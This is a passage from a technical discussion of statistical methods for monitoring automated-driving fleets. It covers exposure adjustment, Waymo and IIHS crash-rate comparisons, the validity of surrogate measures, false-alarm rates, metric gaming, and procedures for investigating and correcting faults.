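The new version brakes unnecessarily less often than the old one on both motorways and city streets, but its overall rate is 80% higher because it did most of its driving on city streets, where both versions brake unnecessarily more often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. To correct for it, analysts can apply the new version's rates to the old version's mix of roads. This gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 5.4 = 1.8 per 100,000 km, compared with 2.0 for the old version. That 10% improvement could easily be chance. The same effect can hide a bad update if it goes first to cars that mostly drive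 on motorways.

Perren and colleagues recommend dividing events by road type, weather, light, manoeuvre and the other road users involved. Where possible, they would use the categories on British police crash forms so that automated driving can be compared with human driving. They would count red-light violations per signalled junction. For some measures they want the share of driving time as well as the number of events, because one long spell of following too closely counts as a single event whether it takes up 1% of a journey or 20%.

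Dividing the data by weather, light and road type quickly produces very small groups. The police forms have nine weather categories and five for light, which makes 45 combinations before road type is included. With 20 braking events a day, the hypothetical fleet would average about one event every two days in each combination. Analysts have to choose the few factors that matter most and combine the rest.

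Weather is particularly difficult because fog may cover one valley and not the next. Perren and colleagues point out that ordinary weather records are probably too coarse to show the conditions where an event took place. They also warn that a manufacturer could choose a sampling method that favours its own operating conditions, so they want the regulator to set the method.

Drivers also differ. Cautious owners may install updates sooner and use the system only on easy roads. As with the surveys, analysts can compare each car's results before and after the update, and track a group of cars without it over the same period.

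A more ambitious approach is to estimate the risk from each driving scenario, such as a car cutting in ahead, and add up the results to estimate total risk. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes using continuous fleet data to estimate how often cars meet each scenario, then multiplying this by the chance and severity of a crash in simulation. This method uses every kilometre the fleet drives, but its accuracy depends on the quality of the simulation and the list of scenarios.

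### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes the best-known comparison of crash rates, and much of the work behind it went into accounting for exposure. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo's percentages imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and 3 serious ones where they would have had 58, differences too large to be due to chance.

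The human figures come from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, the same kind of correction as in the example above but by map square instead of road type. The weighting matters because the human injury rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on this adjustment.

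IIHS's independent study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police. The rates were 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). For injury crashes alone the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure from newer data. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

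The IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records, then about a quarter of the reported crashes, such as those where the automation was off. They judged only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes across all companies serious enough for a reasonable person to report. Other researchers might draw that line elsewhere. Federal rules don't require companies to report the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers them, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for its competitors. The institute's president said the data system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

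Critics object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, as Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on current traffic. It also cites a study with Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the average human-driven vehicle and 90% fewer than recent models. If that is right, old cars explain little of the gap, but the comparison doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver.

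Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives carry no passenger. Waymo answers this well by pointing out that crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle also fell by 82%, and that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board.

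Other limits are harder to remove. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the results can't be extended to rural roads. Waymo also could not adjust for the time of day because it lacks hourly mileage for human drivers, who crash more often late at night. If its cars do more of their driving at night than other traffic does, the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

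According to Infobae, Koopman argues that such dashboards can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures. These crash rates don't count cases where a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

The main weakness of Waymo's comparison for detecting a bad update is that it combines all driverless miles and software versions, so the crash rate changes slowly. In the previous edition, with data to March 2026, Waymo reported 0.71 injury crashes per million miles over 220.6 million miles, or about 156 crashes. Unless it has since revised the earlier counts, the next three months added about 27 crashes in 50.7 million miles, a rate of 0.53. If the rate in those months had instead doubled to 1.42, the combined rate would have risen only to about 0.84, still 78% below the human rate. Waymo says it relies on separate safety checks to approve each release.

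The human rate changes too. It fell from 3.91 to 3.77 between the two editions, mainly because the San Francisco figure dropped from 7.25 to 6.71. Waymo doesn't explain the drop in its comparison, but a plausible cause is that its cars now do more of their driving in quieter parts of the Bay Area.

### Harm too rare to count

When a fleet has had no events of a given type, the rule of three gives an upper limit on their rate. If the true rate were 3 events per n miles, the chance of none in n miles would be e^(−3), or about 5%. After n miles without an event, analysts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 ÷ n events per mile.

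Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in three areas, so it reports "100% fewer" than human drivers in each. The evidence behind these figures differs greatly from area to area.

| | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate | Upper limit per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atlanta** | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% | 0.35 | 0.22 |
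| **Austin** | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| **Los Angeles** | 67.1 million | 10 | under 0.01% | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The data are consistent with Waymo having a higher serious-crash rate than human drivers in Atlanta, but they are strong evidence that its rate is much lower than theirs in Los Angeles. Waymo relies on police reports to confirm serious injuries and marks a case as unknown when it can't get the report, so a count of zero may not be final.

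Deaths are rarer still. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, uses the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It calculates that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. The distance is 250 million miles at the rate of 1.20 that NHTSA estimated for 2024, and 283 million at its estimate of 1.06 for the first half of 2025.

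A single death, whoever caused it, breaks the condition and raises the distance needed at the 2024 rate to about 395 million miles. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit them. Waymo publishes no separate figure for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison.

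Showing that a system is better takes much more driving than showing that it is no worse. By the same kind of calculation as for the staged release, detecting a death rate 20% below the 2024 human rate with 80% power would take about 12 billion miles.

The hypothetical fleet drives about 620,000 miles a day, so it would cover 250 million in 13 months. But if the manufacturer updates the software every month, each version drives only about 19 million miles. Even if nobody dies in that time, the upper limit on the version's death rate is still 16 per 100 million miles, 13 times the average US rate in 2024. Engineers can combine data from different versions only if they can argue that the updates did not make the system more dangerous, which is what they wanted to establish from the data. To assess the risk of deaths, they have to rely on tests and on leading measures, if those measures predict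 crashes.

### Slow drift

An update changes the rate overnight, but other causes take months to change it. Low winter sun may raise the hypothetical fleet's count from 20 to 26 a day between September and December, and analysts could wrongly blame an update released in October. Comparing December with the previous December removes the effect of the season but brings in a year of other changes. If some cars are still waiting for the update, comparing them with the updated cars over the same weeks is better.

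The effects of ageing sensors are harder to notice. Suppose camera lenses slowly become scratched, and the rate of unneeded braking rises by 1% a month. The hypothetical fleet has 600 events a month, with a standard deviation of about 24, so an extra 6 can't be distinguished from normal variation. Analysts who only compare each month with the one before will never see the change, even though the rate rises by half in about three and a half years. If they compare each month with a fixed reference month, the rise stands out after a year, when there are about 676 events. Manufacturers therefore need to compare new data with a fixed reference as well as a recent one.

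New car sales can hide this drift by lowering the average age of the sensors. Analysts can look for it by comparing old and new cars that run the same software on the same roads. If unnecessary braking is more common in the older cars, technicians can clean or replace the cameras on some of them and see whether the rate falls.

Roads change too. A new junction or a faded lane marking may affect only a few hundred metres, so its effect disappears in a national rate and analysts have to look for clusters on a map. Roadworks appear in many places at once and move every week. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. The Phoenix article found no incidents related to freeway construction in NHTSA's data for that city, so Waymo must have acted on something other than crashes recorded there.

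## Testing whether the measures are valid

Deaths and serious injuries are too rare to judge each software version by, so manufacturers rely on more frequent events, such as hard braking and near misses, and on software that sorts recordings and complaints. If these measures don't reflect danger, analysts can reach the wrong conclusion even when their statistics are correct.

### Reliability and validity

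A measure is reliable if it gives the same result each time for the same events. It is valid if it reflects what it is supposed to measure and supports the conclusion people draw from it. A speedometer that always reads 10 km/h too high is reliable, but it isn't a valid measure of speed.

Near misses are hard to measure reliably, partly because they have no widely accepted definition, according to Traffic Technology Today. They also leave no damage or injury to assess, and *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* says people can disagree greatly about how severe one was. Fixed rules remove some of this disagreement, but researchers choose different rules. The same driving data can therefore yield different numbers of near misses, according to *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data*. One rule it lists counts a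 headway below 0.6 s as a near miss, while another uses only acceleration.

There are several kinds of validity, and a measure can have one without the others.

| Kind | What it requires | A measure that has it | A measure that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Content** | The measures together cover everything in the claim | For a claim about crashes and breakdowns, a crash rate plus a count of cars stranded in traffic | For the same claim, a crash rate alone |
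| **Construct** | The measure reflects the quality in question and not something else | Hard braking calculated from wheel speed | Hard braking calculated from a loose phone |
| **Criterion** | The measure agrees with a trusted measure of the same thing | A language model's reading of injury severity in crash reports | The same model's reading of which vehicle struck the other |
| **Predictive** | The measure predicts a later outcome | A braking rate that is high this year on the roads with the most collisions next year | A satisfaction score that stays level before collisions increase |

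Engineers can check content validity by comparing their measures with a published list of qualities. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) reviews several such lists, including one from the Trustworthy Software Foundation that consists of safety, reliability, availability, resilience and security. A crash rate covers only safety, so it would not reveal that a driverless taxi often stops in a junction and blocks it until somebody collects the car.

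Google's *A smoother ride and a more detailed Map thanks to AI* explains that dropping a phone or tossing it into a cupholder can make it seem that the car braked hard. Google therefore also trained its models on trips where the navigation ran on the car's own display.

Analysts of US crash data may make a subtler error by treating a tow as a sign of a severe crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) studies the reports that companies file with NHTSA on crashes of automated vehicles. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, while the other vehicle needed a tow in 159. Jang attributes this to companies collecting any car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. Greater damage is a poor explanation, because the automated vehicle is more often standing still when the other hits it. If analysts count every tow as severe, reversing crashes make up ten times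 as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. If they count only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes qualify as severe.

Injuries are also an imperfect measure of how violent a crash was, because 52% of the driverless crashes involved an automated car with nobody in it. In the crashes Jang compared, somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of those with human drivers. When the driverless car had people in it, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. This estimate is rough because trips with passengers may follow different routes at different times of day.

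Jang used a language model to classify each crash from the company's written account, then compared its answers with form fields that the model never saw. Where a comparison was possible, the model matched the field on injury severity in 97.9% of cases and on which vehicle struck the other in 86.7%. But it recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle. Jang attributes this to how the companies word their accounts.

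### Near misses and hard braking as predictors of crashes

Much of the evidence on near misses comes from studies in which ordinary people drive cars fitted with continuous video and motion sensors. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) compares 68 crashes with 760 near crashes from one such study, the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study. It defines a near crash as an event in which somebody avoided a crash only by a rapid manoeuvre close to the vehicle's limits.

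They set two conditions for using near crashes as a stand-in for crashes. The two should have similar causes, and their frequencies should rise and fall together across settings. They couldn't test causes directly, so they counted contributing factors, such as drowsiness or an icy road. Crashes had an average of 2.04 factors and near crashes 2.14, a difference that could easily be chance. When the conflict was with a vehicle ahead, however, crashes had clearly more factors, 2.93 compared with 2.27.

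Drivers who had more near crashes also had more crashes, with the expected number of crashes 23% higher for each additional near crash. A manufacturer that repeats this analysis on its own fleet has to account for how far each person drives, because people who drive more have more opportunities for both.

When Guo and colleagues combined near crashes with crashes, their estimates of each risk factor's effect became more precise but were always lower than with crashes alone. They consider this tolerable because a factor that looks dangerous in the combined data is at least that dangerous. This is a good argument for research into what causes crashes, but it is less reassuring for a manufacturer with a safety threshold, since an underestimate could let a dangerous version pass.

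*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) re-examined whether near crashes can stand in for crashes, using 2,000 near crashes from a later study, after people had rated the severity of each. The results support using near crashes as a stand-in for events of moderate and high severity. The report leaves extreme crashes to future research, although manufacturers most need a stand-in for those.

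Google Research tested hard braking on a much larger scale by comparing roads instead of drivers. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) covered about 166,000 road segments in California and Virginia and ten years of police-reported crashes. It calculated each segment's hard-braking rate from cars that used Android Auto for navigation in September 2025. Segments with hard braking outnumbered segments with crash data by 18 to 1.

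In both Virginia and California, roads with more hard braking had more crashes, after adjustment for road type, ramps, lanes and bends. But the effect was far stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient on the logarithm of the hard-braking rate was 0.23, compared with 0.02 in California. If these are natural logarithms, a road with twice the hard-braking rate had 2^0.23 = 1.17 times the crash rate in Virginia and only 2^0.02 = 1.01 times in California. Both results are statistically significant, but with 100,000 segments in California even a tiny effect can be. Extreme cases are more informative. One stretch where two busy California freeways merge had over 80 crashes in ten years and more than 70 times the average hard-braking rate for the state's freeways.

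The crashes in Li and colleagues' study came before the braking events, so the study doesn't test prediction, despite its title. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in timing limits their result to factors that stay stable for years, such as road layout. *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) suggests using the events to assess roads, and the data support that use, but not using them to judge a software update. A badly designed junction makes everybody brake hard, but an update that makes cars brake hard more often might cause collisions or prevent them.

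Time to collision is also hard to convert into risk. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that measures of this type can rank events by severity but can't give the absolute risk of a crash. Researchers have not agreed on which value between about 1 and 2.5 s indicates danger, and many events below 1.5 s end safely.

The safety case for the hypothetical fleet of 50,000 cars needs an absolute figure, because its threshold assumes that one in 5,000 unneeded brakings causes a collision. Over three years, the original system would brake unnecessarily 21,900 times. If four collisions resulted, the rate would be about one in 5,500, but with so few collisions the 95% interval would run from one in 2,100 to one in 20,000. The right threshold could then be anywhere from 1.1 to 10 unneeded brakings per 100,000 km, so three years of driving would barely test the assumption.

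### Whether results from human drivers carry over

Guo and colleagues found that drivers reacted in 95% of near crashes but in only 66% of crashes. When the conflict was with a vehicle ahead, drivers reacted in all 377 near crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes. For human drivers, the difference between a near crash and a crash is largely whether they react at all, and a distracted driver often looks up in time. An automated car whose software can't recognise an object won't react at the last moment, so it may have very few near misses and still hit that object every time.

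Driverless cars also have different types of crashes from human drivers. Jang compared up to 576 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share among human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang counted as serious enough to compare. The share of crashes involving a turn across the path of an oncoming vehicle was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, but this result depends more on the language model's reading of the accounts. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, while the ratio for human drivers is one to one.

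*Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS comparison, reports similar results. Waymo's rate of rear-ending other vehicles was 91% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of being rear-ended was 40% lower. These figures imply that Waymo's cars were rear-ended about seven times as often as they rear-ended others. Both studies use the same federal reports, so neither independently confirms the other.

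Needless braking could be one reason other vehicles hit driverless cars from behind. Jang sees no sign of this, because driverless cars were stationary at impact in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human drivers. But a car that is braking hard when another hits it is often still moving, so these figures can't rule out needless braking.

If an automated system has a different mix of crashes from human drivers, analysts can't simply apply the human ratio of near misses to crashes. *Challenges and Recommendations Using Surrogates for Safety Impact Assessment* (2025) shows that adding up near misses from different scenarios can give a badly wrong estimate of an automated system's effect on severe crashes.

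| | Rear-end | Crossing paths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Near misses before an update** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Near misses after it** | 600 | 150 | 750 |
| **Severe crashes per near miss** | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 | |
| **Expected severe crashes before** | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| **Expected severe crashes after** | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Near misses fall by 25%, but expected severe crashes rise by about the same percentage. The paper uses a multiplier for each scenario, as in the third row of the table. But if analysts take the multipliers from human crashes, they again assume that an automated car's near misses turn into crashes as often as a human driver's do.

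### Why intervention counts and crash reports do not rank systems

Of the 159 crashes that IIHS judged likely to be reportable to the police, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 vehicles from other companies. Only Waymo had published its mileage, so we can't tell from these counts whether Zoox had more or fewer crashes per mile than Waymo.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that people often misuse data that companies collect for monitoring or legal compliance by treating it as a comparison between systems. Missing mileage is only one of the problems they describe.

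An intervention count doesn't directly measure safety. A cautious test driver who takes over early will record more interventions than a careless one, while putting people in less danger. California has long published interventions by companies that test automated vehicles there, and its Department of Motor Vehicles describes the reports as records of each company's activity. The companies choose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies. The historical reports also left out certain activities in other states, on private roads and in simulation, so a company's hardest testing could have gone unreported.

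Companies also differ in how they find and record events. Suppose company A has 40 crashes and learns of 95% of them through telemetry, while company B has 60 and learns of only half through complaints. A reports 38 crashes and B reports 30, so B looks safer even though it had more crashes.

Jang found that Waymo and Cruise recorded driverless cars inconsistently. For the type of driver, Waymo enters "None", but Cruise entered "Remote". A search for "None" to find driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 returns 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. Including remote operators adds 120, all from companies other than Waymo.

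Lin and colleagues recommend writing an "evaluation contract" before anyone interprets the data. It would state which ability is being compared, the exposure and driving conditions, how the companies recorded events, and who had access to the evidence. They present this as a concept and haven't tested it on real data.

The same reports are still useful for surveillance, meaning the search for new or growing problems, as Lin and colleagues say. For this purpose, a report with missing details is much better than none. A regulator can notice that three reports describe cars driving into flooded underpasses without knowing the mileage. A manufacturer can see that its own rate has risen without its competitors' data, provided that it still counts events in the same way.

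### A validation procedure

Op den Camp and de Gelder write that test results have value in a safety case only if the tools behind them have been through validation, including simulators and scenario databases. A manufacturer's monitoring needs the same treatment. For the hypothetical fleet, the procedure could look like this:

1. Engineers replay recordings of past faults through the current monitoring software.
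2. They insert simulated faults into copies of the data, so that no car on the road has to misbehave.
3. They measure what share of the faults the software catches, and how long it takes.
4. Experts label a random sample of clips without knowing which ones set off an alarm.
5. The team repeats all this after each major change to the software or sensors.
6. Analysts break down the results by region and by type of road user.

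Replay alone makes the monitoring look better than it is, because the monitoring has already caught most recorded faults. Engineers should therefore include faults that were found only through complaints, police reports or other people's cameras. Replay also can't cover events for which the car saved no data.

Engineers can fill some of these gaps by inserting faults into the data. To test the charts, they might add ten unnecessary braking events a day to a copy of last month's data. To test the triggers, they might add a false obstacle to recorded sensor data. Jang did something similar to test the language model's judgement of whether a crash was serious enough to report to the police. He made 12 kinds of edit to 50 written accounts. When an edit added something that should matter, such as an injury, the model raised its rating in 94% to 100% of cases. When an edit should have made no difference,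 such as renaming the company, the model kept its rating in only 82% of cases overall. A manufacturer could use the same method to test the software that sorts drivers' complaints.

Suppose engineers insert 40 faults and the monitoring catches 34. The detection rate is 85%, with a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 93%. The average delay for those 34 might be three days, but that average leaves out the six faults the monitoring missed. A fairer summary is the share of all 40 faults caught within a day, a week and a month. The result also depends on which faults the engineers think to insert, and the real system may fail in other ways.

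A software update can change how often a trigger fires even when the trigger's rule stays the same. Suppose a car saves a clip whenever the perception model's confidence falls below 50%. A new model may give higher confidence scores to all its outputs, including its mistakes. If the number of clips then falls by half, the new model looks better than it is. Op den Camp and de Gelder want monitoring of systems already on the road to give an early indication when a car responds unexpectedly. CERTAIN, an EU project running from 2025 to 2028, is developing a method for this.

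Results by group matter because a good average can hide a dangerous gap between groups. Koopman and Widen's criteria for acceptable safety include not shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. Suppose the monitoring catches 87 of 95 late detections of people on foot and 3 of 5 late detections of wheelchair users, or 90 of 100 overall. Five cases are too few to show whether the monitoring really works less well for wheelchair users, so engineers should insert more faults that involve them.

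Small regional samples cause the same difficulty. The IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% above the human rate, but this came from only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the overall human rate of about four crashes per million miles, about two crashes would be expected over that distance, so one more or fewer would have changed the result substantially.

### Rare faults and false alarms

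When faults are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 clips that the hypothetical fleet sends each day show a real fault. Software screens the clips with 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of the real faults, and 95% specificity, meaning it leaves 95% of the other clips unflagged.

| | Real fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 495 | 585 |
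| **Not flagged** | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged clips (15%) show a real fault, so a flag is a poor reason to withdraw an update until a person has watched the clip. But the software is very useful for choosing which clips people should watch. The flagged clips contain nine tenths of the faults and take about 20 hours to review at two minutes each, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000.

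Reviewers will see five or six false alarms for every real fault, and some may start to dismiss clips too quickly. A manager can check for this by mixing in clips with known faults and counting how many the reviewers recognise. Engineers can also try to reduce the false alarms by raising specificity to 99%, which would leave 189 flagged clips, 48% of them showing real faults. Raising sensitivity to 99% instead would find nine more faults, but only 17% of the flagged clips would show real faults.

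The daily number of flags is a bad measure of the number of faults. If real faults double to 200 a day, flags rise only 15%, from 585 to 670. If specificity instead falls from 95% to 94%, perhaps because of low winter sun, flags rise from 585 to 684 with no extra faults. Analysts should therefore chart the faults that reviewers confirm.

False alarms also make up a larger share of the flagged clips as the driving system improves. If real faults fall to 10 a day, the software flags about 509 clips, and only 9 of them show real faults. Reviewers will have almost as much work as before but will find far fewer faults, which may tempt the company to employ fewer reviewers.

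The missed faults are harder to count because a random daily sample of 500 unflagged clips would contain one only about every second day. If reviewers find none in 500, by the rule of three there could still be up to about 56 missed faults among all the unflagged clips, and the sensitivity could be as low as 62%. Reviewers would have to label thousands of clips to establish that it is near 90%. Testing with inserted faults takes less labelling but is less realistic.

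### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Suppose the manufacturer of the hypothetical fleet promises its engineers a bonus if hard braking falls by a fifth. The best way to earn it is to stop the software from detecting obstacles that don't exist, but it is much easier to limit most braking to 3.9 m/s², just below the 4 m/s² threshold for hard braking.

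At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about 16 m. If its braking is limited to 3.9 m/s², it needs about 25 m, which is too far if a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead. The limit lowers the hard-braking rate, which earns the engineers their bonus, but it makes the car more dangerous. Any earlier evidence linking less hard braking to fewer collisions no longer applies, because it came from cars without this limit.

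People who review the clips can have the same effect without changing the car. They confirm 600 unneeded brakings a month in this fleet. If they know that their colleagues' bonuses depend on the total, they may accept a distant car or a shadow as a valid reason to brake in 100 doubtful cases. The rate would then fall from 2.0 to 1.67 per 100,000 km.

If engineers train a driving model with a penalty for every deceleration above 4 m/s², training will favour any behaviour that avoids the penalty. That may include swerving around a cyclist when the car should have braked.

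Analysts can look for signs that a measure has become a target. If hard braking is counted from 4 m/s², for example, one sign is a sudden surge of brakings between 3.5 and 4 m/s². The manufacturer can also keep some measures, such as close passes, out of both bonuses and training. If hard braking becomes less frequent while close passes increase, the improvement is suspect. But managers who discuss close passes at every monthly meeting will soon turn them into a target too. A separate team could keep the close-pass data to itself, but engineers would then lack information they might use to fix real faults.

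### Who should validate the measures

A manufacturer that tests its own monitoring can choose easy faults and may have a commercial reason to do so. Lin and colleagues write that the organisation with the best access to the evidence is often the least independent. They don't want to exclude manufacturers, because outsiders often lack the mileage and detailed logs that a serious evaluation needs. They recommend openness about definitions and methods, independent replication, external audits and controlled access to data.

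The IIHS study shows how much outsiders can do with public data, but its researchers had to rely on Waymo for mileage and on the companies for accounts of each crash. *Rise of the machines* also calls the method of coding these accounts unsustainable as incidents increase.

For the hypothetical fleet, an independent laboratory could write the simulated faults and keep them secret until the test. It could also draw the random sample of clips and have its own experts label them. The manufacturer would run the monitoring software and supply the data. The laboratory's staff could watch the clips on the manufacturer's premises so that video of strangers doesn't leave the building.

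If the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, a laboratory that finds many missed faults may lose the contract. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the laboratory and charging the manufacturer a fee. Until a regulator does this, the manufacturer can at least give the work to a team that doesn't report to the head of driving software. It can also let outsiders compare its list of known events with evidence the manufacturer doesn't control, such as police reports or footage from school bus cameras.

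## Investigating, correcting and reporting a problem

In the hypothetical fleet of 50,000 cars, the cumulative sum chart raises an alarm on the fourth day after the faulty update. The cars have braked unnecessarily 120 times since the update, compared with about 80 in four days on the old software. Engineers have to find the cause, limit the harm while they work, correct the fault and check that the correction worked. The manufacturer may also have to tell a regulator.

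### Deciding what comes first

Engineers usually have several problems waiting, so they first triage them, ranking them by severity and frequency. Suppose that in the same week a clip shows a car driving through a red light. Reviewers guess that this happens about once a month, while unneeded braking now happens 900 times a month.

The red-light fault still takes priority. If one in 20 red-light violations causes a collision and one in 10 of those collisions is fatal, the fault causes 0.06 deaths a year. If one in 5,000 unneeded brakings causes a collision, the faulty update causes about 2.2 collisions a year, most of them minor. If one in 200 of those collisions is fatal, the update causes 0.011 deaths a year, less than a fifth as many as the red-light fault.

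"Once a month" is the least reliable number here because it comes from a single clip. One event in a month is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 40 months to more than five a month. Until someone has searched for other cases, it is safer to rank the problem as if its rate were near the top of that range.

Some cases will end without a correction. In May 2026 the European Commission and its research centre proposed guidance on this for new UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer would analyse every occurrence, but it could close a case without making every correction it had identified, after weighing the consequences against the effects of a change. This is reasonable, since every software change can introduce a new fault. But a company should record why it closed each case, so that people can notice if it keeps closing cases of the same kind.

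### Finding the cause

Engineers investigating the unneeded braking start with one clip. A car on a motorway approaches a bridge in low evening sun and brakes at 5 m/s² as it reaches the bridge's shadow. The engineers replay the recorded sensor data through both versions of the software. Only the new version reports an obstacle in the shadow. They then put the old perception model into the new version, and the braking disappears, so the fault is in the perception model, not the path-planning software.

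Replay is enough here because the engineers only need to know what the software detected. They would have to simulate the rest of the scene to find out what would have happened if the car had not braked.

One clip could be an isolated case, so reviewers also search the fleet for similar ones. They find bridge shadows in 44 of the 120 clips, or 11 a day, compared with 1 a day before the update. The other 76 clips average 19 a day, the same as before, so shadows account for the whole increase. The reviewers should also look for shadows in clips of moderate braking, and for words like "bridge" in drivers' complaints, because the hard-braking trigger may miss some cases of the fault.

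The engineers still have to explain why the model changed and why nobody caught the change. Suppose they had added training images of dark debris on the road, and the model learned to treat other dark patches as debris. The pre-release tests contained no bridges in low sun. Correcting only the model would leave that gap in the tests.

This kind of search is harder with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, so there is no separate perception model to swap. In October 2026 Japan raised this with the UN group that writes rules for automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan said it is difficult to see how such a system reaches a decision, to reproduce events and to find root causes after accidents. It proposed agreeing on the problems before considering changes to the rules.

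### Limiting use in the meantime

The quickest interim measure is often to restore the previous software. In the hypothetical fleet this would remove the 10 extra brakings a day but also bring back any faults the update had corrected. The manufacturer could instead disable the system on motorways when the sun is low, or near the bridges where cars have braked. Any such limit has to take effect while the car is parked or after the driver has taken over, because a system that switches off in a bend creates a new hazard.

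BMW's Personal Pilot L3 is a Level 3 system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a dedicated team that works around the clock and analyses every minimal risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet. If these manoeuvres cluster unexpectedly in one region or on one stretch of road, BMW must immediately shut the system down there, under criteria set in advance.

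Analysing every manoeuvre avoids having to choose which ones matter, and it is practical because the manoeuvres should be rare. Setting the criteria in advance means that nobody has to argue for a shutdown in the middle of the night, but the criteria need to be chosen carefully. If the hypothetical fleet were Level 3 and carried out 5 minimal risk manoeuvres a day, at random and with equal probability across 1,000 stretches of motorway, a rule that closed a stretch after two in a week would close one by chance about every 12 days. A rule that required three would close one by chance about once in three years, but a real fault would have to stop a third car before the stretch was closed.

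The evidence that BMW's monitoring works is weak. Werling works for BMW, and the paper presents the team as an example after warning that its examples may sacrifice some realism for clarity. The paper says that the system is "operating within the expected norms" but doesn't give the number of manoeuvres, clusters or closures.

The new UN rules for automated driving require companies to be able to stop their cars remotely, and prevent anyone from reactivating the system until authorisation is restored, according to a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones on Mondaq. In California, a law that took effect in July 2026 lets emergency officials send driverless car companies a message marking an area to avoid. The companies then have two minutes to direct their cars away from it.

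### Correcting the fault and testing the correction

It helps to understand the cause of a problem before choosing a correction, because the obvious correction may cause a different fault. Werling and colleagues give an example, with illustrative numbers, in which an intruder enters the lane of a car that is driving itself in a traffic jam. In simulation, the risk of injury from this one scenario was about ten times the limit for all scenarios together. The car's speed mattered most, because a faster car detected the intruder later and needed longer to stop. Letting the sensors confirm an object sooner would have caused more false braking, and a lower top speed everywhere would have made the system much less useful. Fleet data showed that the intruders came from congested traffic in the next lane, so the engineers limited how much faster the car could drive than that lane.

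In the hypothetical fleet, engineers retrain the model on images of bridge shadows. They need to check that it no longer brakes for shadows but still brakes for debris lying in them. If they replay 500 recordings of obstacles in shadow and the new model misses none, its true miss rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

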